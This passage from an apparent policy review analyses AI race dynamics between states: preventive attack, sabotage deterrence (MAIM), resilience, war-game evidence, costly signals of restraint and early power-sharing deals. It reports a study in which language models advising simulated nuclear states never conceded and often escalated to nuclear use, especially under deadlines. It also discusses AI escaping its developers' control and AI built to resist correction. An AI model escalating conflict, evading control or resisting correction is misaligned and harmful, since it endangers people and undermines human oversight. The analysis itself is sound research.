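Which game best describes the race may matter less once states can monitor each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which mutual restraint benefits both but each is tempted to advance in secret. Restraint can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. Mutual racing also remains stable, so the countries might still race even then, because neither expects the other to stop.

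## Sudden shifts in power and the danger of preventive attack

Instead of speeding up or holding back, a government that expects to lose a race for powerful AI could attack its rival's AI programme, or the rival itself, before the gap becomes too wide. Fearon treats this kind of preventive war as a commitment problem. In 2006, the political scientist Robert Powell generalised the argument, showing that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know each other's strength exactly and would prefer a settlement.

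### A two-period example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and another 1 tomorrow. One state is declining and would win a war with probability 0.7 today but only 0.05 tomorrow. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and whoever wins today keeps the prize in both periods.

Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining state. To prevent a war, the rising state can offer all of today's prize, which is worth 1. A promise to share tomorrow's prize is harder to believe. By then the declining state would expect 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 from fighting, so it would rather get nothing than fight, and the rising state would have no reason to give it more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, less than the 1.2 it expects from fighting today, so it attacks.

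War leaves both sides worse off than a binding deal would. If the rising state could commit to handing over 0.3 tomorrow, the declining state would get 1.3 from peace, more than the 1.2 it would get from war. The rising state would keep 0.7, whereas a war today would give it only 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4. They fight because nothing forces the rising state to hand over the 0.3 when tomorrow comes.

The size of the shift matters a great deal. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, fighting tomorrow would still be worth 0.3 to it. The rising state would then have to offer at least that much tomorrow, even if it had promised nothing, and peace would again be worth 1.3 to the declining state. In this example, the declining state attacks only if it expects its chance to fall below 0.4. Speed matters too, because the rising state can compensate the declining state for a slow decline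 a little at a time, whereas the loss from a sudden collapse is more than all of today's prize can offset.

The example also assumes that the rising state will use its new strength to bargain hard. If the declining state could instead drive the hardest possible bargain tomorrow, it would get 0.25, since its rival would rather keep 0.75 than fight. Waiting would then be worth 1.25, slightly more than war. The danger therefore depends on both the rival's new strength and how the declining state expects the rival to use it.

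Suppose the rising state's new power comes from an AI system that it has only an even chance of controlling. If control fails, neither side gets anything tomorrow, and if the declining state wins a war today, the system is never built. With perfect control, a binding promise of between 0.2 and 0.6 of tomorrow's prize would satisfy both sides. With an even chance of control, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.5. Below about a 43% chance of control, no promise to share tomorrow's prize can prevent the war, and the rising state would have to promise not to build the system at all. Better control makes a promise to share more valuable, but it doesn't make the promise more believable.

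### How a small lead could become decisive

In an IAPS analysis of superintelligence and deterrence, Oscar Delaney describes how AI could produce a shift this large. A country with a small lead uses its AI systems to automate AI research. This produces better systems, which speed up further research, so a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability. The leading country can use that gap to interfere with its rivals' AI projects while its own economy and industry grow much faster than theirs. Eventually it turns its economic advantage into a military one, perhaps with entirely new kinds of weapon. All of this requires AI systems that do what the leading country wants.

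Delaney thinks it more than 50% likely that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. This advantage would depend on the country's lead over its rivals, not on reaching a particular level of capability. A rival whose systems stayed nearly as good as the leader's would be unlikely to end up helpless.

How fast AI improves affects whether a rival would have the reason and the time to respond. The rival may learn of a very sudden advance too late to do anything, while slow progress may never put the leader far enough ahead to be a threat. Delaney expects a pace in between, with the crucial period lasting months to years. That pace is the most dangerous because the rival has time to see the threat and act on it.

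The two-period example also shows how strong a mistaken fear would have to be to cause a war. Suppose the declining state is unsure whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.05 or stay at 0.7. If it stays at 0.7, fighting tomorrow is worth 0.5, so the state can count on that much in a settlement. It then attacks today if it thinks a collapse is more than 60% likely, even if the rival's AI is unremarkable.

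Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would act on such a fear. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction. An attack on data centres might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Automated research has made such rapid improvement more plausible than it was a few years ago, though it is still unclear how outsiders would recognise it.

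### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear weapons could undermine this reasoning in two ways. They make war far more damaging, and they may prevent the weaker state's position from collapsing. If the declining state lost 0.5 by fighting instead of 0.2, attacking today would be worth 0.9. It would do better to wait and collect 1, even if it expected to be helpless tomorrow.

Fearon asks whether a country would ever become that helpless. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, he points to North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack. Now its arsenal makes invasion too dangerous, and America's thousands of extra warheads do not change that. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger side usually wins, and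 a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe and the side that cares more can win. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape retaliation, the leading country would have to destroy its rival's weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks a first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, from finding several submarines at once to making every sensor and missile work. He cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be a problem no computer could solve. A country worried that AI would make its missile submarines easy to find in the ocean could even keep them in a large lake. A perfect missile shield would only push the rival towards other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo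 seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

Fearon concedes that AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders would defeat all of these defences, though he points out that nuclear strategy might then be a minor worry. A more realistic danger, in his view, is that AI erodes a state's confidence in its arsenal and sets off a new arms race. He thinks a deliberate first strike is less likely than one that grows out of a crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to attack.

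In IAPS's analysis, Delaney accepts much of this and doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise every weapon before the victim noticed. A partial success might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Delaney and Fearon still disagree, partly about what counts as losing. If China kept its missiles while the American economy grew to many times the size of its own, it might be safe from invasion, as Fearon argues. Delaney would still consider it disempowered because it would no longer be a great power. It is much less clear that a government would start a nuclear war to avoid that outcome than to avoid conquest.

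Nuclear deterrence is also weaker for territory that a nuclear-armed country does not consider vital, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an opponent seize such territory. His example is Chinese forces using better targeting to disable American ones at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues add that Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would raise the stakes in a dispute that already worries the Chinese and American governments. A war over AI could begin there even if neither side had a decisive strategic advantage or believed it was about to get one.

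### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state unwilling to accept the losses of war might sabotage a rival's AI project instead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the great powers could stop one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to open strikes on data centres. In the standoff they describe, no state tries to monopolise superintelligence, because its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They argue that states will behave this way by default and that governments should make the standoff more stable.

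Powell's logic suggests why the threat might be believable. In the two-period example, sabotage that kept the declining state's chance of winning at 0.7 would save it 0.5 of tomorrow's prize. If the rest of today's bargain stayed the same, the state would gain from sabotage as long as its own losses from it were below 0.5, which makes sabotage a much easier choice than a full war. But a nervous government is also more likely to carry out a threat that would do it little harm, and in Root's model of the AI race, both countries end up sabotaging each other.

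Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend MAIM to work whether or not the racing state can control its AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes their reasoning that a rival threatens other states' survival whether it loses control of a superintelligence or keeps control of a powerful one. Delaney similarly notes that an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than American dominance.

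The two dangers call for different kinds of deterrence. A state that expects to control its AI gives up something valuable when it backs down. A state that fears losing control gives up much less, and sabotage might even save it. Delaney suggests that an American government could present a retreat as a response to its own safety worries, which would be easier if the worries were sincere. But threatening a government cannot restrain an AI system that the government no longer controls. The sabotage would have to happen before control failed, and outsiders might not get much warning, since OpenAI took a week to discover what its own agents had done in July.

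### The odds that sabotage would work

IAPS's analysis breaks MAIM into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, although the roles could be reversed. Delaney gives each claim a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
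- The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same numbers imply a 42% chance that China attacks in this way, and a 17% chance that it attacks and the United States does not back down. That last outcome could range from AI research continuing in underground data centres to a major war. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that MAIM could fail dangerously about two-thirds as often as it succeeds, even on fairly favourable assumptions.

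The figures also leave out some ways the threat could work. If American leaders expected sabotage and expected to give in to it, they might decide not to race, or to race in secret. A secret race would be the worst response for stability, because MAIM relies heavily on what rivals can see.

China would need to know how advanced American systems were, whether a project was speeding up, and roughly how long it had before sabotage would be too late. It would also need to predict what an unprecedented technology could do, which even excellent espionage could not reveal. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, but adds that many influential people there doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might track every technical detail and still fail to foresee superintelligence. The United States would need to understand what would provoke an attack,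 and both countries would need to know whether the other was complying with any resulting slowdown.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think these demands are unrealistic. AI progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence about it would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could trigger an attack. The side that is ahead could also advance in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke a response. Delaney replies that ambiguity can deter. Russian pilots, for example, do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot, but they are more cautious than they would be if NATO countries never did. Delaney also argues that a saboteur can start with minor attacks, which reveal what it objects to and leave time to negotiate. This works only if the victim knows who attacked it and why, so it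 fits badly with the covert methods that make sabotage attractive.

Another criticism, made by Mazarr, is that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. Delaney counters that computing power for AI is still quite concentrated and that defending it would slow the leader down. A saboteur might also need only to make the leader doubt that its own systems were safe to use. Mazarr and Delaney could both be right, because delaying a project for six months is far easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry. It is less clear that six months would be enough, especially since a state that reaches superintelligence before the sabotage begins may be able to prevent it.

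Mazarr also thinks the analogy with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction was stable because the victim of a first strike could still retaliate, so neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would make a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. This seems to be the most serious objection, because the strategy keeps the peace only if governments are always ready to attack. In response to a related objection, Delaney argues that strategic ideas can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

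Delaney considers whether MAIM would be worth having by comparing a future in which it leads to nuclear war, one in which it leads to a long joint slowdown, and one in which the United States races ahead without interference. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chance of making superintelligence safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Sabotage looks more attractive if superintelligence is nearly impossible to control without a pause, but mostly adds a risk of war if control is likely anyway.

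### Riding out a shift in power

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative meant to make a rival's lead less frightening. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however quickly those forces develop. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence while keeping as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

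In the two-period example, this strategy is meant to raise the declining state's chance of winning tomorrow. A government that expected its chance to stay above 0.4 would have no reason to attack today, and its rival would not need to make any promises. Riding out a shift therefore avoids the commitment problem instead of solving it. The strategy also protects the leader, because an attack on well-defended and widely dispersed data centres is less likely to succeed.

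Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but relies more on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also gather better intelligence about the other's programme and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. He accepts that the promises would not achieve much alone, and he centres the plan on resilience, including stronger cyber defences and preparations to keep essential services running during an attack.

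The two approaches give almost opposite advice about data centres. According to Delaney, someone who wanted MAIM to succeed might build them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was going on. Mazarr wants them hidden, dispersed and hardened. If a country began to harden its data centres, a supporter of MAIM might think it was preparing to race.

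Resilience has weaknesses too. Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side total dominance. He acknowledges that leaders who expected a more sudden change might behave as MAIM predicts. If AI improved very quickly, new defences might not be ready in time, since building them takes factories and training as well as ideas. Hardening also does little to stop a state from losing control of its own AI, and it would make a runaway project harder for outsiders to shut down. Mazarr includes loss of control among the threats that society should prepare for, but he treats it as a series of serious, separate incidents. Resilience would help much less if the loss of control were permanent.

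### Evidence from crisis exercises

No government has yet faced this decision, so the closest evidence comes from simulation games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants play the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. An interviewer asked the three senior facilitators what patterns they had noticed over almost 200 hours of play.

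Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the bloc that was losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This roughly fits Powell's argument. The facilitators also reported that several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so players sometimes feared a monopoly that was far from certain. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators came to believe that rivals often needed an agreement protecting each government's autonomy, in effect a promise that the winner would not use its power to overthrow the loser.

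It is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence. The facilitators describe from memory what "often" happened and don't say how many games ended in military action. They also designed the game partly to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules assume rapid AI progress. Players face no real consequences for losing a war, which probably makes them bolder than real leaders.

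RAND has run a larger series of exercises with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 people per session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of the scenarios, which had been run six times. In it, American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already built such a system and asks for government support. The participants have to advise the president.

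Their advice depended heavily on two beliefs. People who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if it made relations between the two countries less stable. People who worried more about AI endangering humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. All the participants saw the same scenario, so their disagreement came from their assumptions about AI. This is some of the most direct evidence that fear of losing control can make people favour agreement, although it comes from six short exercises and the beliefs were not randomly assigned. People who already distrusted China may have been less interested in safety.

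Participants also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether a breakthrough gave its owner a lasting lead. Without that ability, they had to judge a company's claims and an adversary's timetable during the crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion scenario, run four times, in which uncontrolled AI agents carry out an attack and officials must work out who or what is responsible. A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against a country that had not attacked it.

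### Simulated crises between language models

Governments may also ask AI systems for advice in a crisis, and the systems could themselves argue for preventive attack. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

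None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines had the clearest connection to preventive war. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175, about the level of nuclear posturing, to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the next. It seems to have behaved like the declining state in Powell's argument, which has little to lose by fighting once waiting means certain defeat. A random accident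 built into the game turned that campaign into all-out war, and another accident did the same in a second game. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

Payne also found reasoning about closing windows of opportunity in every game that involved a shift in power between the two states. This result is weaker evidence because the scenario description included a statement that the opportunity might not come again. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. The states were fictional, the rules rewarded victory, and there were only 21 games.

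Language models are also a poor guide to what human leaders would do. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which they were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's study is better evidence of the danger of relying on such systems for advice. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have concluded that it was too timid, and could have discovered only at the end of a real crisis that it acts aggressively when a deadline is near.

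## How a leading state could promise restraint and be believed

A country pulling ahead in AI could try to remove its rival's reason to attack. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme: make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival and reward it for staying at peace. Reassurance faces the problem in Powell's example, where the rising state cannot commit to sharing the prize later.

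In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The promise is fairly narrow. The United States could still build powerful AI and grow far richer than everyone else, but it would give up using its lead to destroy or subjugate another country.

A promise of restraint from the United States matters only if the country can control its AI. A pledge about American intentions would do little to reassure a Chinese government that mainly feared an American system escaping control.

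### Why rivals would doubt the promise

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. One is the power shift problem: penalties that would hurt a country today may look trivial once it dominates the world. Other governments can punish a broken promise with sanctions, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might not need their trade or goodwill. If AI made its economy many times larger, even a trillion-dollar fine might not matter much.

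The type shift problem is that a country's intentions can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No modern leader has held that much power, so a rival can't learn much from how American leaders behaved without it.

Current American rhetoric makes a US promise of restraint harder to believe. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future of military power". A rival that took this literally would want more than verbal assurances.

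### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997, and Quek added two more in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by considering when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping its word avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
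|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a military base to show commitment to an ally |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Maintaining that base for years |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | A deposit that the state gets back |

Patell and Guest compare the four in a simple game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

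Suppose that war gives each side a payoff of −2 and peace without exploitation gives each side 0. If the leader exploits its advantage, the rival gets −20, and the leader gets 10 if it is aggressive or 0 if it is restrained. The rival will attack unless it sees the signal it wants.

If the rival wants the leader to spend 1 as a sunk cost, a restrained leader will do it, since losing 1 is better than losing 2 in a war. But an aggressive leader will spend it too, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. Demanding more would deter the restrained leader before the aggressive one. A restrained leader will spend at most 2 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one will spend up to 12, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate.

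Installment costs fail for the same reason. An aggressive leading state can keep bearing them until it no longer has anything to fear. Quek points out that a state may also be able to stop bearing them, in which case it needs a further commitment to make the installments believable.

Tying hands works differently because it penalizes only a leader that breaks its promise. With a penalty of 4, an aggressive leader still gains 6 by exploiting its advantage, but with a penalty of 12 it would lose 2, so it keeps its word. In general, the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. Both kinds of leader then make the same promise and keep it, so the rival can safely stay at peace without knowing which kind it faces.

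A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit them. Foreign governments might have no way to punish the president. Patell and Guest think a damaged reputation would still be some penalty, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

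Reducible costs have the same threshold. If the leader deposits 12 and gets it back only by showing restraint, it again loses more than it gains by exploiting its advantage. Reducible costs improve on tying hands because the deposit consists of real assets and doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. But the power shift problem still applies. If AI raised the value of dominance from 10 to 100, a deposit of 12 would no longer restrain an aggressive leader.

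A signal does reveal the leader's type in one situation. An aggressive leader might think that leaving its advantage unused was even worse than a war, perhaps because the rival would catch up. If the penalty for breaking the promise was also at least 12, this leader would refuse to make the promise. The rival would learn that the leader was aggressive and would then attack, so the signal would not prevent the war.

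Experiments suggest that people are easier to persuade than the players in this game. Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a fictional country was to carry out a threat of war over territory. The country's signal cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon's experiment in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a country's resolve.

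Both experiments were about resolve, so they are weak evidence about promises of restraint. A country that is willing to fight has more to gain from being believed than one that is bluffing, so a sunk cost can be an informative signal of resolve. But a country that promises restraint has more to gain from being believed if it is lying, so a government that judged such promises as it judges threats might trust a signal it should ignore.

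Patell and Guest also let the leading state's intentions change in their game. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability p that a restrained leading state will become aggressive and exploit its advantage. The rival loses 2 by attacking and an average of 20p by waiting, so it stays at peace only if p is at most 10%. If each change of government in the leading state carried a 5% chance of bringing aggressive leaders to power, the cumulative risk would pass 10% at the third change.

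Their formula overstates the problem in one respect. If the penalty already exceeds what an aggressive leader would gain by breaking the promise, it doesn't matter whether a restrained leader turns aggressive, because neither kind of leader would break it. Changing intentions are dangerous when future leaders might value dominance more than the penalty's designers expected.

### Measures a government could take soon

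Patell and Guest propose several measures that need no new technology. None would be enough alone, but they hope that several together might be.

Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. Officials can explain what they want AI for and emphasise uses that benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases. Private assurances prove little, because a state can give them without meaning them. But regular talks let the United States find out whether its rivals believe it, ideally before they decide to attack, and they give rivals a chance to notice if American aims are changing. Mazarr suggests that the United States also provide evidence of restraint by visibly holding back in how it uses new AI capabilities.

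The president could also appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. But foreign governments may not know much about those records, and the next president can replace the appointees.

Oversight of secret weapons programmes might be harder to reverse. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through Special Access Programs. For some of them, the defence secretary can choose to inform only a few senior members and staff of Congress's defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exemption for weapons developed with AI, and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They admit that this could backfire, because a new rule about AI-derived weapons might suggest that some were on the way.

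The United States could also give Congress more say over the use of force. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without its approval, as in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. Any new law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and finish in an afternoon.

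The rules on covert action leave another gap. The president normally has to notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit notice to eight senior members and keep renewing that limit. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires a report only "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest recommend a fixed deadline instead. Congress has not passed any of the broader war powers bills they discuss. A rival might reasonably wonder whether Congress would object to a successful strike anyway.

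Most of these measures bind the government, although companies build the most advanced American AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government could buy the capabilities it wants, and that foreign governments may not see much difference between American companies and the American government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, for example, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as part of American state power.

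### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

If the danger of war became severe, the United States might consider stronger commitments. Patell and Guest describe three, all speculative and far outside current policy.

The first is escrow, in which an independent third party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. Escrow is a reducible cost, and the United States could in theory make it as large as necessary. But if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date and then attack.

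AI chips might avoid this problem. The United States could house many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely to train and run its AI systems. It would never need to take them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips' value might also grow with the value of AI, as long as the United States kept replacing old ones.

The United States would have to keep enough chips abroad that losing them would outweigh the gains from dominance. If it had plenty at home, the host's threat to destroy them would be weak. The United States might also use its new military power to take the chips back, or to stop the host from destroying them. Patell and Guest reply that it would then have to attack both the host and the rival state at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. The host would also need to be independent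 enough to defy the United States, and the United States would still have to trust the host with some of its most valuable technology.

Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can operate only in defence. A missile system, for example, might stay locked until its sensors detected an attack. The locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, although they leave the government free to fire.

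Rivals would need to know that the locks worked, that the United States could not remove them, and that it was not building unlocked weapons elsewhere. The locked weapons would also have to make up a large share of the American arsenal. Even then, the United States might fake an attack to unlock its own weapons, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would have reason to argue for sensors it secretly knew how to fool.

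A simpler lock could disable a missile whenever it entered a rival's airspace, since a missile's location is easier to determine than who started a war. But a missile that shut down in Chinese airspace would be useless for retaliating against China, so a country that relied on nuclear deterrence could not put this lock on its whole arsenal.

Automatic degradation disables valuable American assets if the United States strikes first. For instance, a switch might cut power to important military data centres. An active shield does the reverse, unlocking weapons if the country is attacked. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran resembled automatic degradation in that United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

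A false alarm could leave the United States defenceless, and an enemy might cause one deliberately. An override would reduce that risk, but it would also give an aggressive president a way to escape the penalty. The United States could also build new AI systems that the switch would not affect. Automatic degradation is therefore hard to recommend unless both sides have very reliable ways to detect an attack.

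Patell and Guest also consider building the promise into AI systems, which would either lack the most threatening capabilities or refuse to use them against another country's sovereignty. This resembles proposals for AI that obeys treaties. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse such requests reliably. Even a system that did refuse might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

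A permanent refusal would also conflict with human control of AI systems. People need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but a rival would want assurance that nobody could change this particular goal. If the United States bound its systems more firmly, they might become harder to fix.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, because even a war that the United States won would probably be extremely damaging. This is their reply to the objection that the United States should not weaken itself to comfort its adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

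This is a good reply to someone who has no wish to subjugate China, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks that the threat of American dominance would win valuable concessions, or that China would never dare to attack. The measures also vary a lot in how much the United States would give up. It would give up almost nothing by engaging in regular diplomacy, whereas keeping chips abroad would give another country leverage over the American economy. Patell and Guest also acknowledge the risk that once the United States could bind itself, rivals might press it to make commitments that go well beyond respecting their sovereignty.

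The task is easier if the rival is uncertain. It might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to threaten the rival's survival. In the earlier game, the rival stays at peace if it thinks the chance of being exploited is at most 10%. If it considers each of these three things 50% likely, given the ones before it, the overall chance is 12.5% and it attacks. To prevent this, the United States only has to reduce the third probability, that it would threaten the rival's survival, from 50% to 40%. If the rival were certain of the first two, the United States would have to reduce the third to 10%.

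These numbers depend on how the rival compares exploitation with war. If it thought exploitation would be 100 times as bad as war, it would tolerate only a 1% chance of it, and the last probability would have to fall to 4%. The game also assumes that an attack always removes the threat. A rival that expected its attack to fail would tolerate more danger.

A rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to hold until then. But it would be a mistake to rely on this uncertainty for long, because each impressive new AI system could make a decisive advantage seem more likely. Measures that reassure China today might not be enough in a year.

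### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that while the United States and China are still unsure who will reach superintelligence first, they could agree that whoever does will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

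This follows if each extra bit of power matters less than the one before. Suppose a country values a share s of the future at √s. A guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of winning everything in a race is worth 0.2. So the country should prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to a race, since √0.04 = 0.2. Its rival has an 80% chance of winning everything, which is worth 0.8, so it needs more than 64%, since √0.64 = 0.8. Any deal that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36% is better for both than a race.

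More generally, a country with probability p of winning needs a share of at least p². Once both countries have their minimum shares, 2p(1 − p) of the total is left to bargain over. That is 50% when the odds are even, 32% when they are 80 to 20, and about 2% when they are 99 to 1. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses a different formula, in which extra resources lose their value faster. Under that formula, 98% is left over at even odds and still about 9% at 99 to 1.

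The argument fails if a government values every additional share of power equally, because a guaranteed 20% is then worth the same as a 20% chance of everything, and a deal offers no gain. A leader who wanted supremacy for its own sake might prefer the gamble. If the value of a share were s² instead of √s, the guaranteed 20% would be worth 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most people dislike gambling with their wealth, but leaders who care about outranking a rival may think about power differently.

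As in Fearon's theory, overconfidence can also prevent a deal. Under the square-root formula, if both countries thought they had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand at least 64% of the future, for a total of 128%. Two equally confident countries can reach a deal only if each puts its chance of winning at about 71% or less.

Waiting tends to make agreement harder. If the odds are even today but one country will have an 80% chance of winning by next year, the amount left to bargain over will fall from 50% to 32%, whichever country pulls ahead. Forethought finds that a country already in the lead may still want to hold out for better terms. The weaker country can then offer it a larger share now, which may suit both better than waiting.

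Doubt about control widens the range of possible deals if agreeing would remove the danger, as in the earlier bargaining example. In the 80-to-20 case, an even chance of control would lower the minimum demands from 64% and 4% to 16% and 1%. Replying to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), finm's forum post about Forethought's article, Michael Dickens argued that countries able to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that they can do so safely.

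States could also agree to bad terms before anyone understands what is at stake. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggested settling only general principles and trusting wiser people to interpret them later. This would avoid some mistakes, but vague principles would give the winner more room to interpret them in its own favour.

An early agreement still has to hold after one country learns that it has won. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the winner would then have no incentive to share. Forethought therefore suggests that the two countries could grow in step, so that neither gained a decisive advantage and each could respond to small breaches by the other. They could also limit the deal to a fixed period, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. But near the end of that period, each country would want to be as strong as possible for the next negotiation,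 and the race could start again.

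## Using AI systems to bind states to agreements

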